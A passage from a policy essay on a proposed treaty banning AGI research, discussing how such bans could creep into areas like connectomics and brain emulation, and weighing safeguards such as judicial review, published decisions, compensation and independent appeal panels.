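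A ban on AGI could spread in the same way even without ambitious officials, because each restriction creates a reason for another. In the draft treaty, limits on training already lead to restrictions on research into algorithms and chips. According to the notes to Article VIII, officials might later restrict research on connectomics and on consumer hardware that is good at training AI. Each step makes sense if preventing superintelligence matters more than almost anything else, but that goal sets no limit on how far the restrictions should go.

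A footnote in the draft suggests that governments might extend the legal concept of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that overzealous officials could impose restrictions that inconvenience the public for little or no benefit, and they rely on careful review to prevent this.

Not every regulator expands its restrictions. The NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA within a few years, and Britain's embryology authority has asked Parliament to allow more research. Both bodies worked closely with the scientists they regulated. A body that only forbids research hears mostly from people who fear it, since it has no licence holders to complain. This is a reason to let the same body permit research as well, even though scientists might then gain too much influence over the body.

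Adding brain emulation to a ban on AGI could be an example of this spread, depending on what the law restricts. Requiring a licence to run a human emulation would only close a gap in the original rule. Banning brain mapping because the maps might someday help AI developers would extend the rule to a different activity, on much weaker evidence, and would affect people who might have no interest in AI.

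Legislators may also want to protect emulations from suffering. That could justify a law, but it is unrelated to preventing an AI takeover, so they should debate it separately. If they let an AI authority add such protections on its own, the authority could use the same power to regulate almost any research on the mind.

### Safeguards

People on both sides have suggested ways to limit these harms. The table lists five safeguards and the objections each one best addresses, and compares each safeguard with the draft treaty.

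| Safeguard | Objections it answers | Position in the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow mandate | Spread, lost benefits | Exempts specific applications, but lets officials widen the restrictions |
| Judicial review | Freedom of inquiry, surveillance | The Executive Council reviews decisions, and there is no court |
| Published decisions | Concentrated power, prematurity | Requires public reasons for attacks, but not for research restrictions |
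| Compensation | Lost benefits, displacement | None |
| Independent appeal | Freedom of inquiry, concentrated power | Governments can complain to the council, but researchers cannot |

A narrow mandate would name the danger and the activities that the authority may restrict. Adding a new field, such as connectomics, would require a legislative vote. Casar has moved in this direction. Reason reports that he now also wants a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and that he thinks it might attract Republican votes. But a short bill could still be broad. The existing bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once, without defining it, and a vague definition in the new one could cover any programmer who uses AI to improve AI.

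Marcus, borrowing wording from Aguirre, would also let developers build more powerful general systems once they had shown an independent authority, with high assurance, that they could control them. This would give companies a reason to invest in safety, and work could resume without an act of Congress. But the authority might approve a dangerous system by mistake, so this safeguard suits people who think good evidence of safety is possible.

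Courts can check an authority only if someone argues against it. Between 1979 and 2012, the American court that approves secret surveillance for intelligence agencies usually heard only from the government, and it rejected 11 of more than 33,000 requests. That record is not reassuring, even though officials revised some weak requests before the court ruled. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches for forbidden AI research. Such a judge should also hear from a lawyer representing the target's interests, even if the target cannot know about the search.

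In 1965 the US Supreme Court ruled that film censors had to decide quickly, go to court themselves if they wanted to ban a film, and prove that the ban was justified. An AI authority that wanted to stop a paper could follow the same rules. This would protect scientists from indefinite delays, though a judge might have only days to assess a difficult algorithm.

If the authority published its decisions, outsiders could more easily notice abuse and challenge rules that were no longer needed, but evaders could also learn which ideas were promising. The authority could immediately publish the general category of the research and the reasons for its decision, and share the technical details with a few cleared critics. It should also publish how many projects it had stopped, including medical ones, because the public would otherwise see the dangers of the research without seeing what was lost by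 stopping it.

Legislators would have to write any compensation into the law. In 1887 the US Supreme Court ruled that Kansas owed nothing to a brewer whose buildings had lost most of their value when the state banned alcohol. Britain paid owners for the handguns they surrendered after it banned most of them in 1997. A law banning AI research could provide compensation for work that was legal when it began, and money for researchers to move to another field. This would make the law fairer and give scientists less reason to go abroad, though it could not compensate patients for treatments that were never developed. If the money came from officials' own budget, they would also have to consider the cost of each new restriction.

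An independent appeal is most useful where officials prefer caution to accuracy. In 1995 the United States created a panel to hear appeals from people who wanted the government to declassify documents. It has released at least part of the material in most of the cases it has decided, which suggests that agencies left to themselves keep too much secret. A similar panel could let scientists challenge a ruling that their work is prohibited. Its members would need access to the secret evidence, and someone other than the authority should appoint and pay them.
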